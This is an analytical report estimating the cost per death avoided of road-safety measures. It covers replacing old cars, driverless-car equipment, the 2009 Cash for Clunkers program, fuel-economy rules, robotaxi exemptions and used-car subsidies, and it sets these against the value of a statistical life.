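| Assumption changed | Cost per car | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17,800 | $112 million |
| The owner buys a compact car for $28,000 | $11,900 | $75 million |
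| The new car also has a sixth fewer crashes | $17,800 | $65 million |
| The interest rate is 7% | $29,800 | $188 million |
| The owner gets no pleasure from a newer car | $29,200 | $184 million |
| The new car is driverless and costs $61,000 | $20,300 | $41 million |

The main calculation leaves out the cost of wear on the new car over those ten years, because it assumes that having a newer car is worth that cost to the owner. An owner who doesn't care about having a newer car is making this purchase and every later one ten years earlier, which costs about $29,200.

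The 7% row is closer to what many people would pay. Payments on new-car loans averaged $787 a month in the third quarter of 2026, and one in four financed purchases had a loan of seven years or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. New-Vehicle Transaction Price Sets October Record; Q3 Payments Average $787* (2026).

The old car may also be worth more than $4,700, because cheap used cars are getting scarce. KEYT's *Affordable used cars are vanishing* cites Edmunds data showing that the share of used vehicles priced under $20,000 fell from 55% in the second quarter of 2019 to 32% in the second quarter of 2026. If the old car were worth $8,000, the cost per death avoided would rise to $133 million.

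Replacing an old car, even with a driverless one, is expensive per life saved because old cars travel so little. In the turnover model, a car over 15 years old covers about 6,400 miles a year. Replacing a newer car would affect more miles, but the owner would give up a much more valuable car. A five-year-old car that cost $51,000 is still worth about $23,000, and its occupants are already fairly well protected.

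### Counting only the added cost

People will buy about 16 million new cars next year with or without a new safety technology, so the technology's cost is only the amount it adds to each car, known as the incremental cost.

The lives saved are easy to estimate if the fleet is steady, meaning that sales, scrappage and driving stay the same each year. This year's new cars will then drive as many miles at age ten as today's ten-year-old cars drive now, and the same holds at every other age. Over their whole lives, one year's new cars will drive about as far as the entire fleet drives in a year. They will therefore avoid about as many deaths over their lives as the technology would avoid in one year if every car had it:

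**Cost per death avoided = added cost per car × annual sales ÷ (effectiveness × annual deaths)**

With $10,000 per car, 16 million cars, 80% effectiveness and 36,640 deaths, the cost is:

**$160 billion ÷ 29,312 = about $5.5 million per death avoided**

The mileage assumption holds up well. Light vehicles drive about 2,960 billion miles a year, or 185,000 for each new car sold, and an ordinary car lasts about 200,000 miles. But the 80% is optimistic for all roads, and several other assumptions also favor the technology:

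| Assumption changed | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|
| None ($10,000 per car, 80% of deaths prevented) | $5.5 million |
| Only miles driven by light vehicles become safer (89%) | $6.1 million |
| The cars prevent 70% of deaths | $6.2 million |
| The cars prevent 70% per mile, but people travel a third more (60%) | $7.3 million |
| The alternative is a new car with driver assistance | $8.7 million |
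| The cars prevent 35% of deaths | $12.5 million |
| Lives saved later count for less, by 3% a year | $7.1 million |
| The technology costs $5,000 per car | $2.7 million |
| The technology costs $20,000 per car | $10.9 million |

A driverless car prevents 70% of today's deaths and a new car with driver assistance would prevent about 20%, so the comparison with a new car uses the difference, 50% of today's deaths.

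Timing also matters because buyers pay for the equipment at once, while it saves lives over more than 20 years. Discounting gives less weight to lives saved later, but people tend to be willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, which offsets some of the discount.

The same formula shows why cheap features can be good value even if they save few people. NHTSA's braking rule, for example, costs about $22 per car and just under $1 million per death avoided.

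### The value of a statistical life

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether $5.5 million or $112 million is a reasonable price. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million.

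The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The department updates the figure for inflation and income, and the value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected lifetime earnings. That gave a retired person's life almost no value and ignored most of what people value about being alive. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* describes the newer method, which uses wages. Employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists compare pay and death rates across jobs, controlling for other differences between workers and jobs. If workers in one job earn $900 more a year and face an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year, the implied value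 of a life is $9 million.

The department found 15 such studies that used the national census of workplace deaths. It rejected six, including two whose values, $22 million and $36 million, it considered implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million. It applies the same figure to everyone, regardless of age or income.

Wage studies can mislead because workers may misjudge the danger of a job, and a dangerous job may also be dirty, remote or hard to get. Asking people directly what they would pay avoids some of these problems, but their answers are hypothetical and often don't rise in proportion to the risk. The method also works only for small risks, since someone without $5 million can't pay that much to avoid a 50% chance of death.

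The department recommends also testing values for a life that are 40% lower and 40% higher, which are now $8.5 million and $19.9 million. Replacing the whole fleet costs more per life saved than any value in this range, and so does replacing a 15-year-old car early if no other benefits are counted.

### The highest added cost worth paying

Turning the formula around gives the most that a technology could add to the price of each car and still be worth it for the deaths it prevents:

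**Highest added cost = value of a statistical life × effectiveness × annual deaths ÷ annual sales**

At 80% effectiveness, that is $14.2 million × 29,312 ÷ 16 million = $26,000 per car.

| Deaths prevented | At $8.5 million per life | At $14.2 million | At $19.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $15,600 | $26,000 | $36,400 |
| 70% | $13,700 | $22,800 | $31,900 |
| 60% | $11,700 | $19,500 | $27,300 |
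| 35% | $6,800 | $11,400 | $15,900 |
| 7% (today's driver assistance) | $1,400 | $2,400 | $3,400 |

Driver assistance saves far fewer lives than driverless cars would, but $2,400 is more than enough for the few cameras, radar and software it needs. A driverless car has to save more lives to justify its cost, because its equipment is much more expensive.

### What driverless cars cost now

Waymo's newest equipment costs close to that limit. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its sixth-generation system, which it said could do more at a lower cost (Waymo, 2026). newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that the hardware costs less than $20,000 per vehicle, under half as much as the earlier version. Waymo cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and designed its own chips. If the equipment cost $20,000 per car and prevented 60% of deaths, each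 death avoided would cost $14.6 million, almost exactly the federal value.

The price of a complete robotaxi is less clear. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, the bank Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's Ojai costs about $125,000, down from about $200,000 for the Jaguar I-PACE it replaces. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr reportedly builds the base vehicle for around $38,000. Adding $20,000 of hardware brings the total to $58,000, less than half of Morgan Stanley's estimate. Installation, import duties and low production volumes might explain some of the gap, or the $20,000 might not cover important parts of the system.

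This uncertainty has a large effect on the cost per life. If a robotaxi lasts 350,000 miles and drives a third more miles than an ordinary car would for the same trips, it replaces about 263,000 miles of ordinary driving. An average new car costs about 28 cents per mile over its life ($51,000 ÷ 185,000 miles). The Ojai would cost 22 cents per mile replaced at a price of $58,000, and 48 cents at $125,000. At the lower price, robotaxis would save both lives and money spent on vehicles. At the higher price, the extra 20 cents a mile comes to about $30 million per death avoided, because robotaxis must replace about 151 million miles of ordinary driving to avoid one death.

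Operating costs matter just as much. Staff have to clean and charge each robotaxi and help it remotely when it gets stuck. Every extra 10 cents per mile replaced adds about $15 million to the cost of each death avoided. A private owner would have some of the same expenses. If maps, remote help and sensor repairs cost $500 a year, they would add $10,000 over 20 years.

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results in a segment that lost $7.51 billion in 2025, up from $4.44 billion in 2024, according to Parameter. The segment includes other businesses, but if the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be about $62 for each mile its cars drove in 2025. Much of the money probably went into development and new cities, so this figure is a poor estimate of the cost of running one more car.

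### Private cars or taxis

The best-known cost-effectiveness study of driverless cars found them more cost-effective as taxis than as private cars. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* (Freedman, Kim and Muennig, 2018) simulated 10,000 pairs of drivers over the life of a car, with one driver in each pair having an ordinary car and the other a driverless one. It measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

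| Comparison | Lifetime cost | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Private driverless car instead of an ordinary car | $425,757 instead of $286,146 | $1.4 million |
| The same, with prices expected five years later | $303,535 instead of $286,146 | $173,890 |
| Driverless taxi instead of an ordinary private car | $447,667 instead of $286,146 | $1.6 million |
| Driverless taxi instead of a taxi with a driver | $447,667 instead of $570,032 | Saves money |

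The lifetime costs include the vehicle, parking and maintenance. Freedman and his co-authors considered anything up to $140,000 per QALY worth paying, but private driverless cars cost more than that per QALY even at the later prices.

Taxis did better because they no longer needed a paid driver, whose salary the study put at $27,760 a year. The third row of the table matters more for the national death toll, because most Americans drive themselves. For someone giving up a private car, the driverless taxi was the worst value.

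The safety estimates were rough because Freedman and colleagues had data on only 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles of Waymo driving, all with an engineer in the car. They estimated injuries and deaths from the speeds of those crashes, and concluded that driverless cars would crash 30% more often but have 98% fewer deaths. That reduction is too large, since even perfect light vehicles could prevent at most 92% of deaths.

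The study also seems to overstate the danger of ordinary driving. It assumes each driver has a 6.46% chance of a crash each year and a 0.54% chance that the crash is fatal, which works out to 35 deaths per 100,000 drivers a year. Each driver in the study covers 14,133 miles a year, which at the 2025 fatality rate would lead to about 16 deaths per 100,000. Correcting this alone would roughly double the cost per QALY.

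Freedman and colleagues' price forecast was also too optimistic. They started from $183,666 for a driverless car and assumed the cost of the technology would halve every two years, bringing the price to $56,539 after five years. Eight years after the study appeared, Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai is still more than twice that.

### Injuries and property damage

Crashes injure far more people than they kill, so counting only deaths leaves out most of the benefit of preventing them. For NHTSA, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. The economic cost was $340 billion, which IIHS still cites as the latest official estimate. This covers medical care, lost work, repairs, legal costs and traffic delays. Adding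 lost quality of life brings the total harm to $1.37 trillion:

| Harm from crashes in 2019 | Total | Share | For each death that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $411 billion | 30% | $11.3 million |
| Nonfatal injuries: economic cost | $165 billion | 12% | $4.5 million |
| Nonfatal injuries: lost quality of life | $673 billion | 49% | $18.4 million |
| Damage and other costs with nobody hurt | $116 billion | 8% | $3.2 million |

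If driverless cars reduce injuries and damage by the same percentage as deaths, they also prevent about $26 million of other harm for each death they prevent. Waymo's record supports that assumption, since its reductions in injury crashes and property damage claims are at least as large as the 60 to 70% reduction assumed for deaths.

Savings on medical bills, repairs and lost work could exceed the cost of the equipment. At 60% effectiveness, driverless cars would avoid $204 billion a year in economic costs, including those of fatal crashes, or about $12,700 for each of 16 million new cars. Equipment that cost $10,000 per car would pay for itself even without putting any value on life or pain.

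These amounts are too low now because they are in 2019 dollars. The truck and bus regulator's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) adjusts the economic costs for inflation and values lost quality of life as a fraction of the value of a statistical life. That value has risen 30% since 2019, which would raise the $18.4 million for injuries to about $24 million. ATSSA's *Traffic fatalities up 25% from a decade earlier* reports an estimate of $1.85 trillion in total harm for 2023, though more people also died that year than in 2019.

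Counting the injuries prevented also strengthens the case for replacing an old car early, but not enough to justify the cost. A car that only protects its occupants better doesn't prevent damage to vehicles, so the extra benefit is about $23 million per death avoided. Subtracting it lowers the cost per death avoided from $112 million to $89 million.

### Drivers' time

A driverless car also lets its owner read, work or sleep on the way. Federal guidance values an hour of local personal travel at $21.80, according to a comparison by California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026). That figure is what people would pay to avoid the hour entirely, but the owner of a driverless car still has to sit through the trip.

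Freedman and colleagues assumed that people would recover 30% of the value of their driving time. A car that averages 30 mph spends about 6,200 hours on the road over 185,000 miles. At $21.80 an hour, recovering 30% would be worth about $40,000 over the life of the car, and recovering only 10% would be worth about $13,000. Drivers' recovered time could easily be worth more than the lives saved, which come to $19,500 per car at 60% effectiveness.

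Subtracting each benefit in turn shows how much the answer depends on what counts. A negative figure means that the other benefits exceed the cost of the equipment before the death itself is given any value:

| Net cost per death avoided, at 60% effectiveness | Equipment costs $10,000 | Equipment costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting deaths only | $7.3 million | $14.6 million |
| After subtracting damage with nobody hurt | $4.1 million | $11.4 million |
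| After subtracting the economic cost of injuries | −$0.4 million | $6.9 million |
| After subtracting lost quality of life from injuries | −$18.8 million | −$11.5 million |
| After subtracting 30% of drivers' time | −$48 million | −$41 million |

Extra operating costs could cancel much of this. If upkeep cost $500 a year, equipment that cost $10,000 would belong in the $20,000 column.

The buyer would pay for the equipment but receive only part of the benefit. According to Blincoe and colleagues, private insurers cover about 54% of the economic cost of crashes, and crash victims pay about 23%. The rest falls on governments, charities, health care providers and drivers delayed by crashes. A car that is good value for the country may therefore be a bad deal for its buyer, unless insurers lower their premiums or the time saved is worth the price.

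## Policies that speed up replacement

Paying people to scrap old cars is an expensive way to save lives. The largest American program, in 2009, cost taxpayers roughly $70 million for each death it prevented. Looser fuel-economy rules make new cars cheaper, but they probably save fewer lives than the government claims, because buyers also pay more for fuel. Changing the law on driverless cars costs almost nothing but will have little effect until companies can build many more of them. Help aimed at the riskiest drivers probably saves the most lives per dollar.

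### The 2009 scrappage program

The Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as Cash for Clunkers, ran for eight weeks in July and August 2009. An owner who traded in a car rated at 18 miles per gallon or less got $3,500 or $4,500 toward a new, more efficient one. The old car had to be drivable and less than 25 years old, and a scrapyard then destroyed it. Congress wanted to help carmakers through the recession and save fuel, so the rules included no safety criteria.

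According to NHTSA's *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009), the government paid 677,842 vouchers worth $2.85 billion and expected to spend another $100 million on administration. The average trade-in was 14 years old and had been driven 160,000 miles. Owners said they had driven these cars an average of 9,412 miles in the past year, so many were still the household's main car.

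Dealers sold a lot of cars through the program, but many of the buyers would have bought one anyway. In NHTSA's survey, 88% of buyers said the voucher was their main reason for buying that month. Buyers who would otherwise have replaced their car later said they would have waited 2.87 years on average. But only 27% of buyers returned the survey, and they had just received about $4,200. GAO, Congress's audit office, also pointed out in *Lessons Learned from Cash for Clunkers Program* (2010) that some of the sales would have happened without the program.

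*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) makes a better comparison, between households on either side of the program's fuel-economy cutoff. A household whose old car was rated at 18 miles per gallon could get a voucher, and one whose car was rated at 19 could not. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so any difference in their purchases is probably due to the program. Using records for every household in Texas, the paper estimates that nearly 60% of voucher buyers would have bought a new car in those two months anyway, and that the rest bought at most eight months early.

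Other economists used different comparisons. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared 957 US cities, as NBER's *Cash for Clunkers Had Modest and Short-Lived Effects* describes. Shanjun Li, Joshua Linn and Elisheba Spiller compared the United States with Canada, and Adam Copeland and James Kahn compared eligible with ineligible models. Hoekstra and colleagues list their results:

| Study | Buyers who would have bought in those months anyway | How early the others bought |
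|---|---|---|
| NHTSA survey | 12% | 2.9 years on average |
| Copeland and Kahn | 33% | Up to 7 months |
| Li, Linn and Spiller | 45% | Up to 6 months |
| Mian and Sufi | 55% | Up to 10 months |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Nearly 60% | Up to 8 months |

The four academic studies disagree about how many extra sales the program caused but agree that the increase disappeared within a year. *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis 2020), a review for Congress, lists estimates from 125,000 to more than 500,000 extra sales. If 40% of the vouchers changed when someone bought a car, the government paid about $10,500 for each purchase whose timing changed ($2.85 billion ÷ 271,000).

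### Lives saved by scrapping the cars

Buying a new car a few months earlier saves almost no lives. The larger benefit comes from destroying the old cars, which had 9 or 10 years of use left on average, according to NHTSA. Without the program, dealers would have resold many of them to other drivers.

The scrapped cars would have covered about 6.4 billion miles in the first year (677,842 × 9,412). In 2009, light vehicles drove about 2,630 billion miles and 23,447 of their occupants died, or 0.89 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 57 people would have died in the scrapped cars in the first year. Old cars are driven less each year, so the scrapped cars' remaining 9.5 years amount to about 8 years at the first year's mileage.

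The number of lives saved depends on what people drove instead. The adjusted risk of death is 1.31 in a car over 15 years old and 1.19 in one aged 6 to 15, compared with 1 in a nearly new car:

| What replaced the scrapped cars' driving | Calculation | Deaths avoided | Taxpayer cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | 57 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.31) × 8 | 108 | $27 million |
| Newer used cars | 57 × (1 − 1.19 ÷ 1.31) × 8 | 42 | $70 million |
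| New cars, but only for 4 months and 40% of buyers | 57 × 0.4 × (4 ÷ 12) × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.31) | 2 | $1.6 billion |

These costs are in 2009 dollars, and prices have risen by about half since then. The middle row is probably the most accurate, because the program didn't increase total new-car sales for more than a few months, so whoever would have bought the scrapped car mostly had to find another used one. The gap between old and new cars was wider in 2009 than in the data behind the 1.31, so the true number of lives saved could be somewhat higher.

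A published estimate is close to the middle row. *Car Fleet Renewal Schemes* (Fraga, 2011) calculated that the program would avoid about 2,800 serious injuries through 2030, including about 40 deaths. Most of the benefit came from stability control and general safety improvements. The calculation treats nearly every voucher as an extra new car, which later studies contradict. On the other hand, it places most of the benefit in the first year, while NHTSA's figures for remaining vehicle life imply a slower decline.

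The vouchers moved money from taxpayers to car buyers, so the cost to the country as a whole was lower. Fraga valued the destroyed cars at about €850 million, or $1.2 billion. Including administrative costs, that is about $33 million per death avoided. The program also reduced pollution from old engines, which Fraga valued at about $700 million. Subtracting that benefit lowers the cost to roughly $15 million per death avoided, or $23 million in today's money.

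A similar program in Germany cost taxpayers more per death avoided than the American one, and France's cost less. Fraga estimates that Germany spent about €5 billion to avoid some 60 deaths, or €83 million (about $120 million) each, while France spent €0.6 billion to avoid about 18, or €33 million (just under $50 million) each. Fraga recommends paying only for older vehicles that people still drive, and requiring proven safety equipment on the new ones. The American program's fuel rules worked partly against safety, because buyers replaced 322,872 SUVs and light trucks with passenger cars, which protect their occupants less well in some crashes.

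Death records are unlikely to show whether Cash for Clunkers reduced traffic deaths, because even the highest estimate in the table is only about 14 fewer deaths a year, out of about 34,000 US road deaths annually at the time. Hair, Urban and Chapman (2014), in *Did Cash for Clunkers Reduce Traffic Fatalities?*, planned to compare deaths in eligible and ineligible vehicles before and after the program.

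Safety benefits would justify only a small voucher in a new program. If new cars take over all of the old cars' driving for ten years, replacing 6,300 cars prevents one death. At the federal value of $14.2 million per life, that justifies a voucher of up to $2,250 per car, or $5,900 if prevented injuries are counted too. If other used cars take over the driving instead, the limits fall to about $900 and $2,300. The average voucher in 2009 was $4,209, or more than $6,000 in today's money.

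### How fuel-economy rules affect deaths

Federal fuel-economy standards set the average miles per gallon that each carmaker's new vehicles must reach. NHTSA estimates their effects with a computer model, which connects a looser standard to fewer deaths in four steps:

1. Carmakers spend less on fuel-saving technology, so new cars cost less.
2. People buy more new cars.
3. Used cars lose value, so fewer old ones are worth repairing and owners scrap them sooner.
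4. The fleet becomes younger, and newer cars have fewer deaths per mile.

Two other effects are separate from fleet turnover. Carmakers have less reason to make vehicles lighter, which changes who gets hurt in a collision. Driving also costs more per mile because cars burn more fuel, so people drive less and have fewer crashes. When efficient cars encourage more driving instead, economists call it the rebound effect.

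Driving fewer miles saves lives, but this is a poor argument for a looser standard. A gasoline tax would have the same effect, and people lose the benefit of the trips they give up.

### The 12,700 lives and the critics

In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed freezing fuel economy standards at their 2020 level through 2026. NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the freeze would prevent about 12,700 deaths over the lives of vehicles built through model year 2029. They attributed about half of that reduction to people driving less.

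Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues criticized the analysis in *Science* that December. They objected mainly to the agencies' projection that looser standards would leave the country with about 6 million fewer vehicles in 2029, even though new cars would be cheaper. When new cars get cheaper, used cars usually do too, so more people can afford one and the fleet should grow slightly.

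If each of the 6 million missing vehicles would have covered 10,200 miles a year, and nobody else drove those miles, the error would remove 61 billion miles of driving from the model. At the 2025 fatality rate, the model would then count about 670 fewer deaths a year, even though no car had become safer.

The agencies revised the model before issuing the final rule in 2020, holding total driving constant across the standards they tested, apart from the rebound effect. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and EPA Put Safety and American Families First* estimated that the rule would prevent about 3,300 deaths and 397,000 injuries, with the number of deaths prevented a quarter of that in the proposal. The estimate fell partly because the final policy was milder, raising the standards by 1.5% a year instead of freezing them.

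Even 3,300 avoided deaths are hard to explain by fleet turnover. NHTSA expected up to 2.7 million extra sales through model year 2029, which works out to one death avoided for every 820 extra cars. The age-risk data suggest one for every 6,300, or one for every 3,650 if new cars also have a sixth fewer crashes, so the extra sales would save between 430 and 740 people. Less driving probably accounts for much of the rest.

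The Biden administration reversed the policy in 2022. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026* (2022) raised the standards by 8 to 10% a year and predicted "minimal effects on sales". NHTSA estimated that the new standards would add $1,087 to the cost of a model year 2029 vehicle and save its owners $1,387 in fuel. It also halved the assumed rebound effect, from 20% to 10%, which lowered its estimate of deaths caused by efficient cars.

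### The 2026 rule

Fuel economy standards are loose again. On September 25, 2026, NHTSA's head signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which covers model years 2022 to 2031. New vehicles will average about 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

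In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that the final rule will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300 and, "by encouraging new car sales", save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries. When it proposed the rule in December 2025, it estimated a $1,000 price cut and more than 1,500 lives saved through 2050.

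The injury figure can't be right as described. It amounts to about 158 serious injuries for each death, but crashes in 2019 caused only about 123 injuries of any kind for each death. The figure probably includes minor injuries.

Saving 1,900 lives is possible but requires generous assumptions. A cut of $1,300 is 2.5% of the average new-car price. If each 1% drop in price raises sales by 0.4 to 1% (an elasticity of −0.4 to −1), sales would rise by 1 to 2.5%, or 164,000 to 409,000 cars a year. If that increase lasted through 2050, it would add 3.9 to 9.8 million cars. At one death avoided for every 3,650 to 6,300 cars, they would save about 600 to 2,700 lives.

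That range assumes buyers ignore fuel costs. Over 185,000 miles, a car that gets 34.9 miles per gallon burns about 1,630 more gallons than one that gets 50.4. At an assumed $3 a gallon, the extra fuel costs $4,900, nearly four times what the buyer saves on the car's price. The true difference is probably smaller, because automakers would have met part of the old standard by selling electric cars, whose owners pay for electricity.

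Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much of a car's future fuel cost buyers consider. In past analyses, NHTSA assumed that buyers count about the first 30 months of fuel savings. A new car covers perhaps 35,000 miles in that time, so its buyer would count about $925 of the extra fuel cost. The $1,300 price cut would then be worth $375 to the buyer, and lives saved would fall to between 200 and 800. Buyers who counted more than about a quarter of the extra fuel cost would see the new cars as more expensive, and sales would fall.

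Whether saving these lives costs money is also disputed. The department expects the rule to save Americans $138 billion over five years, in which case it would save both lives and money. But saving $1,300 on each of 16.1 million cars a year comes to only $105 billion over that period. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026), from an environmental group that opposes the change, puts the loss to consumers at $35 billion over the vehicles' lives. That is $18 million per death avoided if the rule prevents 1,900 deaths, or $70 million if it prevents 500. Neither figure includes deaths from the exhaust of an extra 64 billion gallons of gasoline.

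### Permission for driverless cars

Federal law doesn't forbid driverless cars. NHTSA sets standards for the vehicle, and states decide who or what may drive it. A company can build as many driverless cars as it likes if they meet every federal standard. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals, so these standards have not limited its fleet.

Cars that lack equipment federal safety standards require, such as some designs without manual controls, need an exemption from NHTSA. The law has long capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. In early 2026, House members proposed a bill that would set the cap at 90,000.

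The table shows what each cap would allow one manufacturer of robotaxis, if each vehicle lasts five years, drives 70,000 miles a year and avoids one death every 130 million miles:

| Exempt vehicles a year | Vehicles on the road after five years | Deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 7 |
| 90,000 | 450,000 | 240 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 270 |

A higher cap would save these lives only if a company could build and use that many cars. Waymo has 4,488, and its suppliers plan for tens of thousands. The cap could also become irrelevant if NHTSA rewrote its standards to allow cars without a steering wheel, or if manufacturers kept the steering wheel.

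State rules are a more immediate limit. California requires permits, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways. In early 2026 New York's governor proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan after opposition.

State restrictions on driverless cars probably cause few deaths for now, because a company with a few thousand cars can send them to another state. They will cause more once driverless cars are plentiful. If driverless cars would eventually save 11,000 lives a year nationwide, a state with 4% of the country's driving would have about 440 more deaths for each year it delayed the whole changeover (11,000 × 0.04).

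Changing these laws costs the government very little. The main expense is the cars, so the cost per death avoided is about the same as for any driverless car, probably between $5 million and $15 million. Looser rules could let in a company whose cars are much less safe than Waymo's.

### Safer used cars for young drivers

Replacing a risky driver's car saves more lives than replacing an average driver's. About 67 occupants die each year for every million vehicles over 15 years old (6,400 ÷ 95 million). Teenagers have roughly three times the fatal crash rate of adults per mile. If the death rate in their old cars is also three times as high, about 200 occupants die per million cars each year, or one per 1,000 cars over five years.

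The risk of dying in a given crash is about 9% lower in a car aged 6 to 15 than in an older one (1 − 1.19 ÷ 1.31). The newer car also has stability control, which many older cars lack. Fraga assumes that stability control prevents 46% of injuries in single-vehicle crashes and, based on Dutch accident data, that these crashes account for 43% of injured car occupants. If both figures also hold for deaths, stability control prevents 20% of deaths (0.46 × 0.43). Together, the two improvements prevent about 27% of deaths (1 − 0.91 × 0.80), or one death for every 3,700 teenagers who switch.

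A $3,000 subsidy would then cost about $11 million per death avoided, compared with about $33 million for a driver of average risk.

A subsidy doesn't create more used cars, so if a teenager gets a safer car, someone else probably ends up with the older one. The country still gains because the teenager is three times as likely to crash as the other driver, but the other driver's added risk cancels a third of the benefit. That raises the cost to about $17 million per life saved.

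Giving car buyers advice may be better value than giving them money. IIHS and Consumer Reports publish lists of safer used cars for teenagers, and two cars at the same price can differ a lot in weight and equipment. A parent who picks the one with stability control gets most of the safety benefit at no extra cost.

### Retrofits

Adding safety equipment to an old car avoids the cost of a new one, but most of the best technology is hard to add. Automatic braking has to control the brakes, so aftermarket devices usually just warn the driver. In GM's cars, warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by only 20%.

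About 182 million light vehicles have no automatic braking, and about 1,300 people a year die in the rear-end crashes those vehicles cause. If warning devices in all these vehicles prevented 20% of the deaths, they would save about 260 people a year, or one life for every 70,000 devices, if each device lasts ten years. A device would have to cost less than about $200 for the deaths it prevents to justify its price. At $500 per device, each death avoided would cost $35 million.

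Retrofits make more sense for drivers with a known problem. An alcohol interlock, which requires a breath test before the car will start, can go into almost any car. Drunk driving causes about one death a year for every 26,000 light vehicles (289 million ÷ 10,992). If an interlock costs $1,000 a year and prevents half of those deaths, it is worth the money for any driver whose risk of causing a drunk-driving death is at least 3.7 times the average. The risk for people convicted of drunk driving is probably well above that.

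### How safety reaches poorer households

New-car buyers get new safety equipment first, and most poorer households get it when those cars reach the used market. If every new car had a feature starting in 2027, a family that buys ten-year-old cars would wait until 2037 for it.

One advantage of the delay is that the first owner pays most of the cost. If a feature adds $1,000 to the price of a new car and loses value at the same rate as the car, it adds only about $270 after ten years. In the turnover model, the car still has 39% of its lifetime miles left at that point, so the second-hand buyer gets 39% of the protection for 27% of the cost. The deal is worse if the feature needs an expensive repair, as a driverless car's sensors might.

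Scrapping programs interrupt this process. The 2009 vouchers went to people who could afford a new car, at an average list price of $22,450, and the program destroyed old cars that poorer buyers might have bought next. NHTSA acknowledged that people who couldn't afford a new car might find fewer used cars and spare parts. The harm was probably small, because the program covered only 0.3% of the fleet. But a program large enough to change the national death toll would remove many more cheap cars.

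In 2020 California was offering rebates of up to $7,000 on new electric and hybrid cars, according to Canis. The program, which has since closed, was aimed at lower-income residents and didn't require them to trade in an old car. If every $7,000 rebate had replaced an old car for ten years, the cost would have been about $44 million per death avoided (6,300 rebates × $7,000). The program's purpose was cleaner air, so safety was only part of the benefit. A subsidy for a used car with stability control would cost less per household and reach people who couldn't afford a new car even with $7,000 off.

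## Comparison with other spending that saves lives

The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Driverless equipment that adds $10,000 to the price of each new car would cost about $7.3 million per death avoided, roughly 1,500 times as much. The gap between driverless equipment and American safety programs is much smaller. The gap with charities also matters less than it seems, because car buyers would pay for most of the equipment and wouldn't otherwise give that money to charity.

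### How to compare unlike programs

Cost per death avoided is the simplest measure, but it counts a death at 20 the same as a death at 85. An American born in 2024 can expect to live to 79, according to LAist's *U.S. life expectancy hits a new high*, so a person killed at 20 loses about 60 years.

Cost per life-year is the cost divided by the years of life saved rather than by the number of lives saved. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also account for health, so a year with a serious disability counts as less than 1 QALY. A nonfatal injury that lowers someone's quality of life from 1 to 0.7 for 30 years takes away 9 QALYs. Studies of poorer countries often use disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which Disease Control Priorities, a reference work on global health, defines as years lost to early death plus years lived with disability.

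Most studies also discount later costs and benefits. At 3% a year, the rate Freedman and colleagues used for driverless cars, a year of life 20 years from now counts as 0.55 of a year today (1 ÷ 1.03^20). For someone with *n* years left to live:

**Discounted life-years = (1 − 1.03^−*n*) ÷ 0.03**

Sixty years shrink to 28 and ten years to 8.5, so discounting reduces the advantage of saving the young.

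### One road death in life-years

Life tables from CDC, the federal public health agency, give the average number of years left at each age. The next table combines approximate values for each age group with the ages of the people killed in 2024, which come from IIHS:

| Age | Deaths in 2024 | Average years left | Life-years lost | Discounted years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 795 | 73 | 58,000 | 29 |
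| 13–19 | 2,899 | 62 | 180,000 | 28 |
| 20–34 | 10,884 | 53 | 577,000 | 26 |
| 35–69 | 18,801 | 31 | 583,000 | 20 |
| 70 and over | 5,679 | 10 | 57,000 | 8.5 |
| **All known ages** | **39,058** | **37** | **1,454,000** | **21** |

The average person killed on the road loses about 37 years of life, or 21 after discounting. That is probably about a year too high, because 72% of the victims were male and men die younger.

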